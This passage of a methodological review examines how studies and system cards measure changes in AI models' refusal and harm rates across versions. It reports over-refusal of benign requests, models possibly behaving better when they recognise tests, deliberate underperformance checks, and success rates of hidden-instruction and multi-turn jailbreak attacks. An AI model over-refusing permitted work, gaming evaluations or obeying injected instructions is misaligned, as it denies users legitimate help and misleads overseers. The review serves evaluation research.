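GPT-5.4 Mini showed the opposite pattern, refusing 42% of dual-use requests but only 11% of clearly harmful ones. This may be partly because the researchers judged the two sets of answers differently. For the clearly harmful set, they searched the first 600 characters of each answer for phrases from a list of refusals, and GPT-5.4 Mini often deflects a request without openly refusing it. When they compared the phrase list with the three judges on 150 answers, the list missed four refusals, all of them hedged.

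The paper also defines a refusal in three different ways. The definition covers direct refusals and unresponsive answers in the methods section, direct and indirect refusals in the results, and all three in a supplement's description of the main test. Under these definitions, Gemini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts would be 9.0%, 17.0% and 19.6%, respectively. Opus's rate would hardly change, because nearly all its refusals were direct.

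### Counting answers or counting prompts

To test whether the versions of Opus differ, the researchers compared 703 paired responses from each version using McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the two versions behaved differently. In 112 pairs, Opus 4.6 answered and Opus 4.7 refused, and in one pair the reverse happened.

However, five answers to the same prompt aren't independent evidence. The 23 newly refused prompts account for up to 115 answers, so the 112 changes are largely the same 23 changes counted five times.

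The result is still convincing when counted by prompt. If each changed prompt were equally likely to change in either direction, the probability of all 23 changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)²³, or about one in four million. Each of the 21 benign prompts comes from a different matched set, and the same calculation for them alone gives about one in a million.

If fewer prompts had changed, the conclusion could have depended on whether answers or prompts were counted. Suppose only three prompts had changed, all towards refusal, with all five answers to each prompt changing. Treating the 15 answers as independent would give a probability of about 0.00006, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a shift. Counting the three prompts instead would give 0.25, which is not evidence of a shift.

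Confidence intervals have the same problem. The published interval for Opus 4.7's refusal rate on benign prompts, 70.8% to 81.6%, treats 235 answers as independent, although they are five answers to each of 47 prompts. If the five answers to each prompt always agreed, there would be only 47 independent observations, and Wilson's method would give an interval of about 63% to 86%. The interval for Opus 4.6 would be about 22% to 48%, so the two versions would still be clearly different.

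The researchers did allow for such dependence when they compared Anthropic with the other providers. They estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models. The interval is 15 to 30 when answers are grouped by prompt, but 6 to 78 when they are grouped by model. The wider interval is better here because the test covered thousands of answers but only four Anthropic models.

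### Model weights and the served system

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to an input. Customers of a hosted model use the weights through a system that can also include the provider's own filters and instructions. The change between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could come from the weights or from those filters and instructions.

The researchers think the refusals come from Anthropic's served system, and not necessarily from its models' weights. As evidence, they cite that 2,218 of the 2,223 Anthropic refusals (99.8%) had the same recorded reason, "safety policy". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reason codes are the study's own, and its software automatically assigned "safety policy" to every response that came back marked as filtered, without consulting the judges.

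The filter marks are better evidence. All of Anthropic's refusals of the 15 clearly harmful requests were marked as filtered, as were the great majority of its refusals in a follow-up test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.3% of benign, 91.5% of borderline and 100% of dual-use prompts, almost exactly the same rates as Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A filter shared by all three models would explain the match.

If there was such a filter, the identical results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 provide little evidence about their weights, because a blocked request doesn't show what the model would have answered. Opus 4.7 may have refused more only because Anthropic gave it a stricter filter.

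#### Changing the system prompt

The researchers ran a follow-up test to check whether the results depended on the system prompt. They sent 36 of the prompts to five models with four alternative system prompts.

| Share of answers that were refusals | No system prompt | Model told to act as a careful researcher | User described as a credentialed researcher | Model told to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
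| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |

The researchers see the stability of the Claude models' refusal rates as a further sign of a filter outside the model. This is weak evidence because both models refused all borderline and dual-use prompts under every system prompt, so their rates could vary only on the 12 benign prompts. On those, Sonnet's refusal rate ranged from 41.7% to 61.7% and, strangely, was highest when the system prompt described the user as trustworthy. The confidence intervals for these two rates overlap, although the paper says they do not.

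Nova Pro overtook Sonnet when the system prompt told the models to refuse when in doubt, although the paper's main text also claims that the ranking of providers stayed the same throughout.

This check didn't include Opus 4.6. The best substitute is Sonnet 4.6, which had nearly the same rates in the main test. Opus 4.7's refusal rate on benign prompts was 38 to 58 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6's under each of the four alternative system prompts, so the jump in Opus 4.7's refusals probably doesn't depend on the system prompt used in the main test.

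The follow-up also shows that replacing a judge can distort refusal rates. Two of the three original judges were unavailable, and one of the substitutes labelled 58% of the answers it reviewed "unresponsive", although many were long and technical. Without a system prompt, DeepSeek R1's apparent refusal rate was 93.3% when the researchers counted unresponsive answers as refusals and 15.0% when they left them out.

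#### Opus 4.8

The leaderboard for *RefusalBench* has since added Claude Opus 4.8, tested on 29 May 2026. The model refused 57% of benign prompts, 93% of borderline ones and all the dual-use ones, or 83% overall. Again, two of the three judges were new. The change of judges probably matters less for Anthropic's models than for others, since filtered responses never reach the judges.

Across the four versions, the refusal rate for benign prompts was 33%, 33%, 77% and 57%. Extrapolating from earlier versions would have missed both the rise in the third version and the fall in the fourth.

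### Eight multimodal models and two rounds of human ratings

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used human judges. The three researchers work at Appen, which supplies human-labelled data. They had 26 professional testers write 726 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, half text only and half with an image. They sent these to four multimodal models and later to a successor of each.

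| Attack success rate | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

The newer GPT and Claude models did worse than their predecessors, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models did slightly better. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the main text and the table give different rates for the older models. In the text, GPT-4o's rates are about 7% with images and 4% without, which would make the increase to GPT-5 about 21 points instead of 8. Qwen's improvement also disappears if the text's rates are used. The changes Ford and colleagues report match the table. Pixtral Large is also much bigger than Pixtral 12B, so that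 comparison mixes size with generation.

#### Different raters

Seventeen people rated the older models' answers, and twelve rated the newer models' answers. If the second group was stricter, all four newer models would tend to look worse. Two of them looked better, so stricter raters can't explain all the changes. But they could explain some of the increase for GPT and Claude, and the other two families may have improved more than the ratings show.

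Ford and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for how severely each person rates. The standard error is about 0.06 for comparing GPT-4o with another older model, but about 0.24 for comparing it with a newer one. Changing the raters therefore made the comparison between generations, which was the purpose of the study, about four times less precise. The statistical model also didn't fully converge, so these estimates are provisional. If the second group of raters had also rated a sample of the older answers, the study could have shown directly whether that group was stricter.

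#### Refusals as harmless answers

People rated each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). A refusal went into the lowest category along with helpful, harmless answers, so a model can get a worse harm score just by refusing less.

Suppose an old version refuses 60 of 100 prompts and the new version refuses 10, and both give harmful answers to a fifth of the prompts they don't refuse. The harm rate over all prompts then rises from 8% to 18%, and a developer looking for the cause should examine why the new version refuses less.

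Something similar may have happened between GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4o had an estimated 83% probability of refusing prompts with an image and a 40% probability of refusing text-only prompts, while GPT-5 had a probability below 1% for both. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about half the prompts GPT-4o answered led to harm, compared with about a quarter for GPT-5. GPT-5's answers would then be safer than GPT-4o's, even though its attack success rate was higher.

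That calculation is rough because the refusal figures are a model's estimates, not simple shares. They also contradict the paper's text, which describes the Claude models as refusing the most, whereas the table of estimates shows GPT-4o refusing far more. In both the text and the table, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused less than the versions they replaced. But until the discrepancy over how often each model refused is resolved, nobody can tell how much of the rise in harm comes from fewer refusals.

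### Three snapshots of Gemini 2.5 Pro

A model can also change a great deal while its version number stays the same. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models try to talk someone into something harmful when instructed to. GPT-4o played the person and also judged whether the tested model had made an attempt.

While the team was developing the test, Google twice replaced the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it offered. The team therefore had results for the previews from 25 March and 6 May 2025, and for the full release of 17 June, which it tested in August. To make the comparison fair, it tested the full release on the older list of topics it had used for the previews.

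The May preview very often attempted persuasion on extreme topics. The full release did so about 50 percentage points less often in two of the five harmful categories, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors. Each category has only 20 topics, so a 50-point drop is about ten topics.

The choice of judge is unlikely to explain a drop this large. In a separate check, Kowal and colleagues had five models judge the same conversations, in which GPT-4o tried to persuade a user played by Gemini. GPT-4o attempted harmful persuasion in 57% to 74% of cases, depending on the judge. A difference of 10 or 15 points between two snapshots could therefore disappear with another judge. GPT-4o's refusal rate also varied with the simulated user. It was 28% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 19% when Gemini did.

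Kowal and colleagues had told Google about their results, and they partly credit their research for the improvement. That may be right, but Google could already have been working on the problem. In preliminary tests, other developers' newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made almost no attempts at harmful persuasion.

A 2025 paper that reports a harm rate for "Gemini 2.5 Pro" without naming the snapshot could be about any of these three. Nobody outside Google can rerun the withdrawn ones, so researchers who want to apply a better judge to them have to use saved conversations.

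### Older and newer chatbots in mental-health conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines harms that build up over a conversation, such as a chatbot gradually confirming a user's delusions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated 30 kinds of user, each with one of five psychological vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as getting permission to do something risky. Each of nine chatbots had three conversations of up to ten turns with each kind of user, for a total of 810. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

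Newer versions generally scored better than older ones, but Grok 4 scored worse than Grok 3 and had the worst score of all nine chatbots.

The general trend rests on very few comparisons. The study has three clear pairs of older and newer versions: Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Grok 3 and 4. Two of these upgrades brought an improvement and one didn't. The study's statistics cover four families, so the analysis must also have counted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro as two versions, although they are a smaller and a larger model of the same generation. More conversations would measure each upgrade more precisely, but they wouldn't help much to predict the effect of the next one.

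In a mental-health audit, Weilnhammer and colleagues found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, whereas Ford and colleagues found it more likely to give harmful answers. Both could be right, because the two tests treat refusals differently. In Ford and colleagues' test, a model could get the best score on every prompt by refusing, and GPT-5 refused less. The audit also penalises a chatbot for poor support or for encouraging dependence, so refusing to talk wouldn't guarantee a good score.

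#### Is the judge biased towards Claude?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Since Claude models played the users and did the scoring, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested Sonnet again with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. They conclude that Sonnet's lead wasn't due to favouritism, because 1.9 is still below GPT-5's 3.02.

However, those two figures come from different pipelines. Changing the pipeline moved Sonnet's score by 0.9 points, nearly half of its original lead. The other chatbots might also have scored differently with GPT-5 as the user and judge, and only a retest of all nine would show whether the ranking holds.

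Other checks are more reassuring. When GPT-5.2 was used as a second judge, its scores correlated strongly with the original ones (r = 0.91). The study also collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 with the automated judge's scores for single turns, but the clinicians agreed even less with each other (0.41).

### Comparing the designs

All these studies kept something fixed between versions, but not the same things.

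| Comparison | Requests | Results for the older version | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | Same prompts | New test in the same month | Same three models |
| *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.8 | Same prompts | Earlier results reused | Two of three models replaced |
| Ford and colleagues | Same prompts | Earlier results reused | 17 people, then 12 |
| Kowal and colleagues | Same topics, new conversations | Earlier results reused | GPT-4o |
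| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Same kinds of user, new conversations | New test in the same audit | Same Claude models |

The comparison of Opus 4.5 to 4.7 has the strongest design. Its main weaknesses are that it covers one narrow field and can't separate the effects of the weights from those of the filter.

The mental-health audit generated new conversations for each version, so the simulated user could respond to what the chatbot said, as a real person would, and a developer couldn't train the model on a fixed list of prompts. But two versions never face quite the same test, because a slightly different first reply leads to a different second message. The audit ran each conversation three times, which helped to show how much this mattered. Scores from single conversations were fairly consistent (an intraclass correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean perfect agreement).

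Retesting the old version isn't always better than reusing its results. A new test shows how the provider serves the old version today, possibly with a filter that didn't exist when the model came out. Saved answers show what users got at the time, but they were collected with the old settings. An evaluator with access to both should use both. If the same judge labels both sets of answers and the results differ by more than reruns ordinarily do, the provider has changed something about the old version or the evaluator's settings have changed.

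### Changes under an unchanged name

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, as Suzuki saw on a small scale with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The best-known study of this problem, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared GPT-4's March and June 2023 snapshots. The March snapshot directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions, and the June snapshot answered 5%. Over the same period, GPT-3.5's rate of direct answers rose from 2% to 8%. OpenAI gave the snapshots different dated names, but it switched customers who requested just "GPT-4" from one to the other.

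The study also became famous for an apparent sharp drop in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the original test contained only primes. The March snapshot nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June snapshot nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither was good at the task. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but the test made the change look like a loss of ability. A refusal test that contains only harmful prompts has the same weakness, because a version that starts refusing everything will look like a great improvement.

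There is otherwise little evidence about unannounced changes in harm and refusal rates. The studies of Opus, Gemini and the other recent models compared differently named or dated versions, and none was designed to retest a named snapshot after several weeks. Requesting a dated snapshot protects an evaluator from a switch like GPT-4's, but it doesn't guarantee that the provider's filters stay the same. Retesting the old snapshot on the same day as the new one would reveal such a change, if the provider still offers the old snapshot.

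## Rates published by developers and recurring outside audits

Developers publish harm and refusal rates in system cards, the safety reports they release with a new model. Comparing two consecutive cards may not show how the models have changed, because developers often change their tests from one card to the next, and those changes can be large enough to reverse the result.

### The same model in two cards

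Anthropic published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and two smaller models in the Opus 4.5 card, and new rates for the same three models in the Opus 4.6 card. The harm rates cover only harmful requests.

| | Harm rate, 4.5 card | Harm rate, 4.6 card | Over-refusal, 4.5 card | Over-refusal, 4.6 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.13% | 2.05% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.69% | 1.30% | 0.10% | 0.26% |
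| Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.31% | 0.23% | 0.83% |
| Opus 4.6 | | 0.36% | | 0.68% |

The newer Opus model's card, which has both models on the same test, shows that the over-refusal rate fell from 0.83% for the older model to 0.68% for the newer one. The older model's own card gave its rate as 0.23%, so taking each model's rate from its own card would make over-refusal appear to have tripled.

Anthropic warns below the tables that results for previous models "show variance from previous system cards", which it attributes to adding new prompts and languages. The new language was Hindi, and the new prompts included a category on high-yield explosives.

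Hindi accounts for only a small part of the change. Opus 4.5's average over-refusal rate rose from 0.24% to 0.72% over the six languages that both cards cover, and including Hindi raises it to 0.83%. Most of the increase must therefore come from the new prompts or some other change in the pipeline. The English rate rose only from 0.17% to 0.22%, while the Korean rate rose from 0.17% to 0.92%. The tables break the results down by language but not by topic, so outsiders can't tell whether the explosives questions were responsible.

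English is also an exception in the comparison between the two Opus models. Opus 4.6 refused 0.37% of harmless English prompts and Opus 4.5 refused 0.22%, although Anthropic describes the trend as consistent across all languages.

The stated margins of error are probably too narrow. Opus 4.6's harm rate is 0.36% ± 0.05 points. If that is a 95% interval, it would require about 55,000 independent answers, but the test has only 6,000 handwritten prompts. Anthropic apparently counted each translation of a prompt, with and without extended reasoning, as a separate observation. This is the same problem as counting five answers to one prompt separately in *RefusalBench*, and it makes the small difference in harm rates between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 even less certain.

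The test changed again for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of that model's card, Anthropic added a category on illegal drugs, split one category and merged two others. On the revised test, Mythos Preview had a harm rate of 2.16% and Opus 4.6 had about 0.8%, double the rate in Opus 4.6's own card. Mythos Preview's rate was therefore nearly three times that of Opus 4.6 on the same test, but six times the older Opus 4.6 figure.

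Rates from outside tests can differ from those in the cards by much more. *RefusalBench* found that Opus 4.6 refused a third of benign requests about biological research. Anthropic's figure of 0.68% covers 15 topics, so the two results are compatible, but a biologist could learn little from Anthropic's figure about how often the model refuses requests in their field.

### What the two cards record

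The next table lists the main harm and refusal tests in these two cards. "Not stated" means the card doesn't give the detail alongside the results.

| Card and test | Change to the test | Older models shown | Safeguards | Answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, single requests | Five languages added | Three | Not stated | Not stated |
| 4.5, long conversations | Cases added on cyber harm and self-harm | Opus 4.1 | Not stated | Ten runs per case |
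| 4.5, malicious coding in Claude Code | A few prompts changed | Three | Off and on | Ten runs per prompt |
| 4.5, malicious computer use | Expanded to 112 cases | Three | Off | Not stated |
| 4.5, hidden instructions in computer use | New test | Sonnet 4.5 | Off and on | 1 and 200 attempts |
| 4.6, single requests | Hindi and explosives added | Three | Not stated | Not stated |
| 4.6, harder single requests | New test | Three | Not stated | Not stated |

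Anthropic must have run the older models on at least the new prompts and languages, since the cards include those results. Neither card makes clear whether Anthropic also collected new answers to the old prompts. If it reused the old answers, those results come from an earlier state of the served system.

The judge is harder to identify. Anthropic names Sonnet 4.5 as the grader for political bias and Haiku 4.5 as the grader for attacks on a browser extension. For WebArena, a capability test, it discloses that it replaced GPT-4 with Sonnet 4.5 in part of the grading and rewrote the instructions. But it doesn't name a judge next to the single-request results in either card. Harm rates are so low that if the judge's false positive rate rose by just 0.1 percentage points, that would be enough to explain Opus 4.5's increase from 0.22% to 0.31%.

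Anthropic also warns against comparing failure rates in the long conversations between risk areas. Each case has its own grading guide, and the cases may differ in difficulty. The grades also don't account for severity.

### Why developers replace their tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to 0% or 100% that it can no longer tell them apart. Anthropic's test of 150 malicious coding requests is an example. Opus 4.1 refused 96.0% of them, Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7%, and Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused them all. A model that refuses all 150 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 2%, and the test can't show any further improvement.

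Anthropic wrote that its single-request tests were also nearly saturated, though still useful for detecting whether a new model had got worse. It therefore built a harder version alongside them, with 140,000 machine-generated prompts in English. In this version, the harmful requests were less explicit, and the harmless ones came with elaborate justifications or an academic framing. The over-refusal rates below are all for English.

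| Harmless prompts refused | Original test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |

The models that refused least on the original test refused most on the harder one, and Opus 4.6 went from worst to best. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long, detailed justification as a sign of deception. In one example, a supposed medical student described a hospital placement at length and then asked about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined, while Opus 4.6 answered.

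So the harder test mostly measures how a model reacts to elaborate backstories. That is useful to know, but it isn't a more sensitive measure of what the original test measured, and joining the two into one series would be a mistake. The new harmful requests, however, were hardly more difficult than the original ones. Opus 4.6's harm rate in English was 0.89% on the original test and 0.82% on the new one.

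With so many prompts, differences that don't matter can still be statistically significant. On the harder test, Opus 4.5 had a harm rate of 0.72% and Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0.82%. Anthropic calls the difference statistically significant but found no meaningful difference in safety when it looked at the answers.

Developers also change tests to keep up with how people misuse models. Anthropic updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance for this reason when it evaluated Claude Sonnet 5. Another reason to change tests is that a model may have seen publicly known prompts in training.

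Developers sometimes change what a model should refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model's safeguards let every user search source code for security flaws, while those of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, did not. A test that counted help with such searches as harmful would show a higher harm rate for Opus 5, but only because Anthropic had decided that the help was acceptable.

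### Safeguards on or off

Anthropic tested malicious requests in Claude Code, its coding tool, with and without two simple safeguards. One was a system prompt with extra instructions. The other reminded the model to check whether a file was malicious whenever it read one.

| Malicious requests not refused | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.8% | 15.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 36.9% | 4.9% |
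| Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 3.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 22.2% | 2.7% |

The failure rate fell from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 in both columns, but by different amounts. Without safeguards, it fell by 30 points, to less than half of Opus 4.1's rate. With safeguards, it fell by only 13 points, but to about a sixth of Opus 4.1's rate. Comparing Opus 4.1 without safeguards to Opus 4.5 with them would make the improvement look far larger than it does in either column.

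Which column is more useful depends on the reader. A customer of Claude Code needs the results with safeguards, because Anthropic applies them in the product. A company that builds its own tool on the model may not have those safeguards, so it may need the results without them. Results without safeguards are also better evidence about the model itself. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests without safeguards, but about equally capable with them.

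Readers can easily miss that results in the Opus 5 card include safeguards unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, because Anthropic states this only once, in the introduction. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the system prompt used on claude.ai, its consumer site, than through developer access without a system prompt.

### One attempt or 200

The number of attempts has at least as large an effect. Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan to test whether instructions hidden in a web page or file could take over a model doing a task for a user. The attacker learned from its failures and had up to 200 attempts. These results are for the models without extended reasoning.

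| Attack success rate | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Coding, Sonnet 4.5 | 29.9% | 87.5% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 28.6% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.5 with safeguards | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| Computer use, Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 85.7% |
| Computer use, Sonnet 4.5 with safeguards | 18.9% | 92.9% |

On coding tasks, a single attempt was 43 times as likely to succeed against Sonnet 4.5 as against Opus 4.5, but with 200 attempts, success was only five times as likely. If each attempt had carried an independent 0.7% chance of success on every task, 200 attempts would have succeeded against Opus 4.5 on about 75% of tasks. The actual figure was 17.5%, so the risk was concentrated in a few tasks.

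The rate of successful attacks on Sonnet 4.5 in computer use, measured over 200 attempts, was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them, but the increase is almost certainly noise. All the 200-attempt figures for computer use are multiples of one fourteenth, so Anthropic probably used 14 scenarios, and the increase is one more scenario in which an attack succeeded.

With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in the computer-use test, which Anthropic described as fully saturated. If the test had only 14 scenarios, a model with a true rate of 19% of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds would still get a perfect score about one time in 20.

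OpenAI's system cards for o1, o3 and GPT-5 relied on single attempts, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The site compares o1's 5% success rate for malicious code with the 0% rate for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 200 attempts, but rightly cautions that the two figures don't measure the same thing.

Even so, the article's comparison contains errors. Its table gives the 0% without mentioning that it applies only with extended reasoning. The article also gives 4.7% as Opus 4.5's one-attempt rate for coding, and later as the model's result on a different Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's coding results are 0.3% with extended reasoning and 0.7% without. A journalist who had gone through the cards mixed up these figures, so buyers probably will too.

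VentureBeat also reports that outside testers broke through GPT-5's defences 89% of the time at first, and less than 1% of the time after two weeks of patches. The article doesn't give enough detail to show whether the tests were the same before and after. If they were, a system card published on launch day was out of date within two weeks.

### Developer access and consumer apps

Outside auditors can test the products people use and apply the same procedure to every company. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) did this in *Online Harms AI Audit* for the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University in Canada. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI on six kinds of harm that a proposed Canadian law covers, such as inciting violence and encouraging children to harm themselves.

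An open-weight model played a persistent user who started with an innocent question and had up to 20 turns to get a specific harmful answer. Another open-weight model judged whether it succeeded. Steel and colleagues used ten harmful goals, each in English and French, with up to three conversations for each. They reached the tested models through both the consumer apps and a service for software developers. Meta AI had no public developer access at the time.

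| Successful attacks out of 60 | Developer access | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 37 (62%) | 40 (67%) |
| ChatGPT | 37 (62%) | 23 (38%) |
| Claude | 1 (2%) | 4 (7%) |
| Meta AI | | 3 (5%) |

Overall, 145 of the 420 attacks (35%) succeeded, but that average doesn't describe any of the products well. Pooling by route is also misleading. The success rate was 42% through developer access and 29% in the apps, but only the app figure includes Meta AI. For the three products with both routes, the app rate is 37%, which reduces the apps' apparent advantage from 13 percentage points to 5.

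The remaining difference comes entirely from ChatGPT, and Steel and colleagues explain why they can't attribute it to the app. They tested GPT-5.3-chat through developer access, but the app gave their free account the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the more powerful GPT-5.5 the rest. The Gemini app also switched between two models. Only Claude used the same model, Haiku 4.5, in the app and through developer access, and its results differed by three attacks out of 60, which could easily be chance.

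Meta AI's rate was low for a different reason. Its filter cut off 87% of the conversations, often at the innocent opening question, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. The audit didn't measure over-refusal, as Steel and colleagues acknowledge, so these blocks didn't count against Meta AI.

The results also varied between repeats. In 27% of the 140 combinations of product, route, language and goal, some attempts succeeded and others failed. For Gemini, the share was 50%. Some of this variation arose because the attacker wrote new messages each time.

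#### Two releases of Gemini

Google released a new version of Gemini Flash during the audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated the whole developer-access test with the same goals, attacker and judge. The overall success rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but the rates in some categories changed a great deal.

| Successful attacks | Gemini 3 Flash preview | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Child self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
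| Cyberbullying | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Terrorism, English only | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Fake intimate images | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All categories | 35 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

This looks like the pattern Paraschou and colleagues found in bias tests, where opposite changes cancelled out, but it is based on much less data. The cyberbullying result comes from a single goal, attacked three times in each language, and the self-harm result comes from two goals. Steel and colleagues also picked out the largest changes after seeing them all, so some would probably shrink in a repeat. The drop for self-harm is more believable than the other changes because a separate measure supports it. The newer model offered a crisis line or similar help in 9 of 12 conversations, up from 2 of 12.

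The categories also differed in how dangerous the answers were. The cyberbullying answers were generic insults, while some of the self-harm answers contained information that a child could act on.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to treat a situation as a test. If a model behaves better in situations it treats as tests, its measured harm rate will be lower than its rate in real use. The size of this error can change between versions.

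Suppose two versions both give harmful answers to 4% of certain requests in real use, but never when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 10% of test prompts, its measured harm rate is 3.6%. If the new one recognises 50%, its measured rate is 2%. The new version looks much safer, although users get harmful answers just as often. Running both versions through the same pipeline wouldn't fix this, because the new version would still recognise more of the test prompts.

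The error could also go the other way. A model that decides a scenario is fictional might see no harm in playing along.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 reasoned about whether it was being tested more often than Opus 4.1, about as often as Sonnet 4.5, and less often than Haiku 4.5. It attributed the difference from Haiku to removing some training material that had accidentally encouraged such reasoning. VentureBeat cites UK AI Security Institute measurements showing that the rate of such reasoning fell from 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5 to 12.7% for a preview of Opus 4.5. VentureBeat also claims that the rate fell from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, which contradicts Anthropic's report. According to the same article, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that GPT-5 could sometimes identify the exact evaluation it was in.

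These findings show that models sometimes recognise tests, but not that recognition lowers harm rates. Showing that requires comparing a model's behaviour with and without recognition. Anthropic examined Opus 4.5's internal activity and concluded that awareness of being tested "was not masking bad behavior to a significant degree". This is the most relevant evidence in the cards, but it comes from the developer and applies to one model. Opus 4.5 also showed awareness mostly in unusual or unrealistic scenarios, so the problem may be smaller for ordinary single requests.

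A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5 to search 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals or deliberately poor work. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi doubts that evaluators can rely on models to keep revealing such behaviour in their visible reasoning.

Comparing tests with real use avoids some of these difficulties. Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 5 and reported attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It found no case of the model deliberately underperforming. But employees rarely ask for the things that harm tests ask for, so this rate can't be used to check the harm rates from those tests.

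Steel and colleagues call their findings a lower bound, partly because of evaluation awareness. That seems right only for a user as persistent as their simulated attacker. Most people don't spend 20 messages trying to get a chatbot to write propaganda, and the audit doesn't estimate how often they would see a harmful answer.

### Keeping a test and changing it

Developers have good reasons to change their tests. If Anthropic had kept only its original prompts, it would not have learned that Sonnet 4.5 refuses one in 12 harmless questions that come with a long explanation. A test that stays the same also becomes easier to train for, and may omit new kinds of misuse.

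Auditors have equally good reason to keep tests the same. Steel and colleagues could compare two releases of Gemini because they changed only the model. They used open-weight models as attacker and judge, which nobody can withdraw, so another team could run the same test years from now. The audit cost about $42 in model fees, excluding the computer that ran the attacker. Steel and colleagues argue that regulators should therefore require repeated independent audits of each product instead of a single test before release.

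Developers could run their original tests alongside harder ones, as Anthropic already does. But Anthropic keeps adding prompts to its original test, so even those rates aren't strictly comparable over time. It could fix this by publishing a separate rate for the prompts that haven't changed, which would take almost no extra work because it already has the answers.

Outsiders would still have to take the developer's word for the rest. They can't read most of the prompts to check whether the supposedly harmless ones are harmless, and they can't relabel the answers. OpenAI may give them even less information. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's review of the GPT-5.5 card, calls the card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

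Consumer apps are the most opaque. Steel and colleagues found that Google and Meta have released safety filters for others to use but don't disclose whether they use them in Gemini and Meta AI. Anthropic reports using its filters in its products. When an app's harm rate falls, the company may have retrained the model, added a filter, rewritten the system prompt or switched free users to a smaller model, and an outside auditor usually can't tell which.

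## Statistical methods for comparing two versions

Evaluators who can still run both versions of a model should send them the same prompts and compare the labels prompt by prompt. This paired design shows how many labels changed in each direction, which can't be calculated from the two overall rates.

### Counting the changed prompts

Suppose version 1 refuses 100 of 1,000 prompts and version 2 refuses 120. Both columns of this table fit those rates:

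| Number of prompts | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions refuse | 95 | 10 |
| Only version 1 refuses | 5 | 90 |
| Only version 2 refuses | 25 | 110 |
| Neither refuses | 875 | 790 |

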